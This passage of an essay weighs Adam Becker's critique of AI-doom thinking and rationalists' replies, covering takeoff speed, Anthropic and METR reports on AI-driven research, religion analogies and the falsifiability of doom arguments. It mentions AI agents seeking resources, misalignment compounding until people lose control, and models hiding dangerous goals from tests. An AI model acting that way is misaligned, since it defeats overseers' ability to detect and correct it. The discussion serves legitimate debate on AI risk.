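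The evidence so far supports Collier on speed. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and she observes that it has spent plenty of time there. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four years after the release of ChatGPT. That is far slower than "foom", but it is very little time to write laws and set up international inspections.

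AI could also be dangerous without becoming superintelligent. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments and expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies don't change. Anthropic describes a worse possibility in a report on AI that builds AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company fears that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This could happen over years as well as weeks.

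A slow takeoff gives people time to react only if they can tell that it has begun. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain and treated a doubling as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that finding on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered.

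## Is belief in AI doom a religion, and how have rationalists answered Becker?

Becker thinks the evidence for superintelligence is thin, and that so many clever people expect it anyway because the belief gives them what religions give. He told Riley that the people in his book "have invented a new religion that harkens back to old ones" while claiming to act in the name of science.

### Technological salvation

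The creed, which Becker calls technological salvation, promises an end to every human problem, including death. In a passage Riley read from the book, Becker describes superintelligence as a "benevolent godhead" and says the rationalists share the goal of reducing all problems to computer science. Its believers, like Christians, expect a being of enormous power to come, perhaps within their lifetimes, and bring either paradise or destruction. Farrell also mentions something like a hell in Roko's Basilisk, a notorious rationalist thought experiment in which a future AI torments people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the original post from LessWrong and has denied believing the argument, so it is a poor guide to what rationalists think.

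Becker grew up in a secular Jewish family and told Riley he had always seen Christianity from outside. While writing the book, he asked Christian friends what certain words and ideas meant to them. He credits Meghan O'Gieblyn, who wrote *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, with having already connected the themes he was looking for. O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, and later found in Ray Kurzweil's predictions much of what she had given up, including the resurrection of the dead.

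A religion also tells its followers what to do with their lives. Becker doubts that Yudkowsky spends much time worrying that he is working on the wrong thing. Becker thinks it is comforting to have "the inside track on the truth", even if the truth is that the apocalypse is near. But he told Riley that he gets the same benefit from his own work, which he sees as part of resisting a political crisis in America, so he is frightened but doesn't feel directionless. This weakens the parallel with religion, as does the sense of mission that doctors and climate scientists often have.

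Fear of death is a more distinctive sign of religion. Manuel Del Río, who summarised the book chapter by chapter, paraphrases Becker in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum as concluding that this fear ultimately drives effective altruists and rationalists alike. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Becker visited its offices in Oxford and interviewed Anders Sandberg, a researcher who wears a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

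This fits people who expect superintelligence to make them immortal better than it fits Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill him and everyone he knows. He first wanted to build AGI himself and later came to fear it, and wishful thinking doesn't usually lead people from hope to fear. Becker could reply that religions frighten people as well as comfort them. Farrell's review gives an example from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists worked and saved so hard because they feared damnation.

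Becker has a better objection to the promise of salvation, which he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, and that an aligned superintelligence could end it by preventing later disasters. Thorstad points out that for humans to last a billion years, the average yearly risk of extinction could be no higher than about one in a billion. Even then, the chance of surviving the whole time would be only about 37% (0.999999999 to the power of one billion). He doubts that anyone could know so far ahead that the risk would be that low.

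One commenter on Del Río's post replied that self-sufficient settlements on different planets would make humanity very hard to destroy. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be one in ten billion. The commenter granted that a hostile AI might reach every settlement, in which case the collapses would not be independent. Thorstad's argument is therefore a problem for people who expect AI to keep humanity safe forever, but it does not count against the prediction that AI will kill everyone, since that would take only one disaster.

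### What the resemblance shows

Becker claims that belief in superintelligence resembles religion, came from religion, and is false. He gives separate arguments for the last claim, which he needs because a belief can resemble or even descend from a religious one and still be true.

In Becker's own field, cosmology, the physicist and Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". This sounded a lot like Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly for that reason. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from all over the sky, which the theory had led physicists to expect. Most cosmologists then accepted that the universe had a hot, dense beginning, without needing to decide how much Lemaître's faith had influenced him.

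In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot draws the inference that this example rules out, arguing that the predicted AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones and that the warnings are therefore "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of ancient anxieties. A better version of this argument is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which is some reason for suspicion. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of past predictions will contain only failures. Many of the failed prophets also relied on scripture or revelation, whereas MIRI's argument has premises about training and goals that an outsider can check.

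Why people hold a belief matters more when the believers are cited as evidence for it. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote that "it's worth listening" when the founder of the field raises the alarm. If people enter the field because it offers them a mission and a hope of living forever, the number of worried people in it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. According to Del Río, Becker also cites Melanie Mitchell's objections that surveys about AI risk leave AGI undefined, use unrepresentative samples and collect probabilities with no real basis. These are good reasons not to defer to the believers. But Ladish himself told readers to evaluate the arguments on their own, and doing that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

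*Will AI lead us to extinction?*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper Ara, drew on Becker's history of Yudkowsky and the Extropians to explain why the heads of AI companies seem so passive about a technology that alarms them. Someone who thinks AI could also bring paradise has a reason to keep building it despite the danger.

Farrell compares these leaders to the alchemists who won the support of Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor, for their search for the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to turn other substances into gold, heal diseases and prolong life. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. Farrell doesn't think such visions are stupid, and he accepts that the breakthroughs in AI might not have happened without them. When he republished the review in October 2026, as *What AI debates have to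 do with alchemy*, he still called Becker's book "great".

The comparison to alchemy works for immortality, which AI hasn't delivered. It works less well for the technology itself, since Rudolf's alchemists never made any gold, while AI had solved some famous problems in mathematics by the end of 2026. It is also an odd comparison for Yudkowsky's warning, because he fears what will happen if the AI companies succeed, whereas an alchemist wasted his patron's money by failing.

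Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejected the worldview behind the book but still considered its warning. The reviewer for Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's transhumanism but thinks it would be unwise to dismiss them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only question that matters is whether the book is right.

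### Eugenics, racism and the company rationalists keep

Becker also criticises the rationalists' politics and their ideas about human beings. When Riley suggested that transhumanism was connected to eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who has children, Becker said there was "a lot of eugenics here". He mentioned that Vernor Vinge had called Isaac Asimov's dream of willing slaves beautiful, and brought up Yudkowsky's mansions with robot servants. Both examples are about servants, so they are weak evidence of eugenics.

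The Arc review contains something closer to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if people reengineered themselves, their more intelligent descendants might find a way to build superintelligence safely. Like the eugenicists, they want people to be more intelligent. But eugenicists forced people to be sterilised, and someone can want to enhance human intelligence without supporting that.

The charge of racism has firmer evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and in 2023 he apologised for the email. On sexism, Becker told Riley that the people he writes about are "almost all guys", which shows that the group is mostly male but not how its members treat women.

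Becker also objects to the community's ties to Peter Thiel and Curtis Yarvin. Thiel was an important early donor to MIRI and invested in DeepMind. Yarvin is a blogger who wants to replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive. He used to comment on the blog where Yudkowsky published his early posts, and a few LessWrong readers became his followers. But Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, wrote a long rebuttal of Yarvin's movement in 2013, so Yarvin's presence is poor evidence of what rationalists generally believe.

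Wood, the futurist, accuses Becker of using such material to avoid people's arguments. By his account, Becker sets aside Bostrom's views on AI because of what Bostrom said about race, and Elon Musk's because Musk thinks it would be fairly easy to make Mars habitable. That would be a mistake, since Musk could be wrong about Mars and right about AI. But Wood doesn't quote any passage where Becker argues this way. A person's record also matters when he wants others to take his word for something, so someone who has badly misjudged Mars should have to give his reasons when he predicts the arrival of AGI.

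Wood gives "three cheers" to the part of the book about the billionaires' arrogance, and since 2021 he has lectured on what he calls the Singularity Shadow, the hype and wishful thinking around the subject. But he thinks critics like Becker notice the hype and wrongly conclude that there is nothing else. He also says Becker treats people who are uncertain about the chance of doom as if they were unconcerned about it, much as some people use uncertainty about the climate as an excuse to do nothing. Someone who can't tell whether a risk is 1% or 50% shouldn't treat it as zero. But climate scientists can narrow their estimates with measurements of past warming, and forecasters of AI doom have no evidence nearly as good.

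Del Río found Becker's chapter on effective altruism "a little bit (only a little)" less ad hominem than the one on rationalists. He doesn't speak for either group, and says he is probably not an effective altruist. His post gives no examples from the rationalist chapter. He complains that the effective altruism chapter says little about the movement's work against malaria and poverty, and doesn't mention that the philosopher William MacAskill gives away up to 50% of his income and the philosopher Toby Ord up to 30%. These omissions make Becker's portrait of effective altruists less fair, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

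### The Atlantic review and the rationalists' replies

In September 2025, five months after his own book came out, Becker reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic. In the excerpt on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, he calls the book "tendentious and rambling, simultaneously condescending and shallow". He says that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case" and rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies". Karpf, a friend of Becker's, recorded a conversation with him about the book. In his notes, Karpf complains that it dismisses the problem of defining intelligence. The notes also include Karpf's joke that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood, which Becker apparently didn't find funny because he thought it was true.

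The complaint about assertions and analogies is much more useful than the one about Scientology, because it concerns the argument. Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries agree with part of it. MacAskill, for example, thought the book's parallels with evolution were quite bad, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The complaint about definitions is weaker. When The New York Times made a similar complaint, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. A critic can still argue that the definitions are bad, but has to show why.

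In his two round-ups, Mowshowitz responds to many critics of the book, including MacAskill, Clara Collier, Gary Marcus and Robin Hanson. He doesn't mention Becker in either, though the first appeared within days of the book's publication and may have predated Becker's review. Mowshowitz says the worst reviews were easy to shrug off and came from sources that are "reliably terrible in similar spots".

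He also explains some critics by their motives, suggesting that many of the attacks come from worries about credibility or respectability. Collier says MIRI takes a similar stance, that the rest of the field is delusional because it doesn't want to admit that humanity is doomed. Becker's remarks about fear of death have the same weakness, because someone who fears death or worries about looking respectable may still be right.

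The round-ups do count against calling the rationalists a cult, because cults don't usually publicize this much disagreement with their founders. Mowshowitz recommends the book but thinks its authors are overconfident. He also cites a sympathetic reader who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and another who liked the first two parts but would tell people to skip the third.

Alexander's quarrel with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who is sceptical of AI doom, shows how a leading rationalist responds to a prominent critic, though it isn't about Becker. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of making personal attacks on social media and challenged him to a public debate. In an open letter, Pinker denied the accusation, said such debates were a bad way to find the truth, and listed his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. On 6 October Alexander (2026), in *An Open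 Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", joked that he had proposed a debate only because California doesn't allow duels, and said he would respond to the arguments "out of obligation". Pinker continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

Alexander felt insulted but still thought he had to answer Pinker's arguments. Becker makes it easier for rationalists to ignore his arguments by mixing them with remarks about their psychology and their friends.

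### Could anything count against doom?

People often complain that nothing could refute a religion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say much the same about Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments to help AI automate people's work, and they begin the essay by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They have a business interest in the answer, though that doesn't make them wrong. A LessWrong post, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, reproduced the essay with a commenter's replies.

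The case for AI doom doesn't rest on a popular book alone. MIRI's *The Problem* also makes the argument, without including a fictional story. Becker himself wouldn't put much weight on the word "unfalsifiable", since he told Riley that falsifiability "is not all it's cracked up to be" and that it doesn't define science. But the complaint reflects a serious problem. MIRI argues that bad behaviour by an AI is a warning and that good behaviour may be a trick, so every result can seem to support the theory.

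In his 2007 post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky explained why this can't be right. By Bayes' theorem, if one result of a test would make a hypothesis more likely, the opposite result has to make it less likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous goal. A dangerous model misbehaves in 30% of tests, because it usually hides its goal, and a safe model misbehaves by accident in 10%. If the model misbehaves in a test, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 75%. If it behaves well, the probability falls to about 44%.

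If MIRI treats bad behaviour in tests as a warning, it must therefore treat good behaviour as reassuring, though the reassurance can be slight. The better dangerous models are at hiding, the less their test behaviour distinguishes them from safe models. If they misbehaved exactly as often as safe models, neither result would change the probability that a model is dangerous.

Parts of Yudkowsky's case can also be tested before anyone builds a superintelligence. Some AI agents sought resources in 2026, as he had predicted, but his forecast that AI would jump quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein has been less accurate. Ladish defends Yudkowsky but calls this forecast "quite wrong". He thinks people might be able to use AI that isn't yet strongly superhuman to help make later systems safe, and suggests that Yudkowsky may not have changed his mind enough in response.

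Nobody can safely test the final step of the doom argument, in which a superintelligence defeats humanity, but researchers could support or weaken the argument by studying its parts. For example, they could give models hidden goals and measure how often tests reveal them. Scientists can estimate the damage from a full nuclear war in a similar way, by studying blasts, fires and the effect of smoke on the climate.
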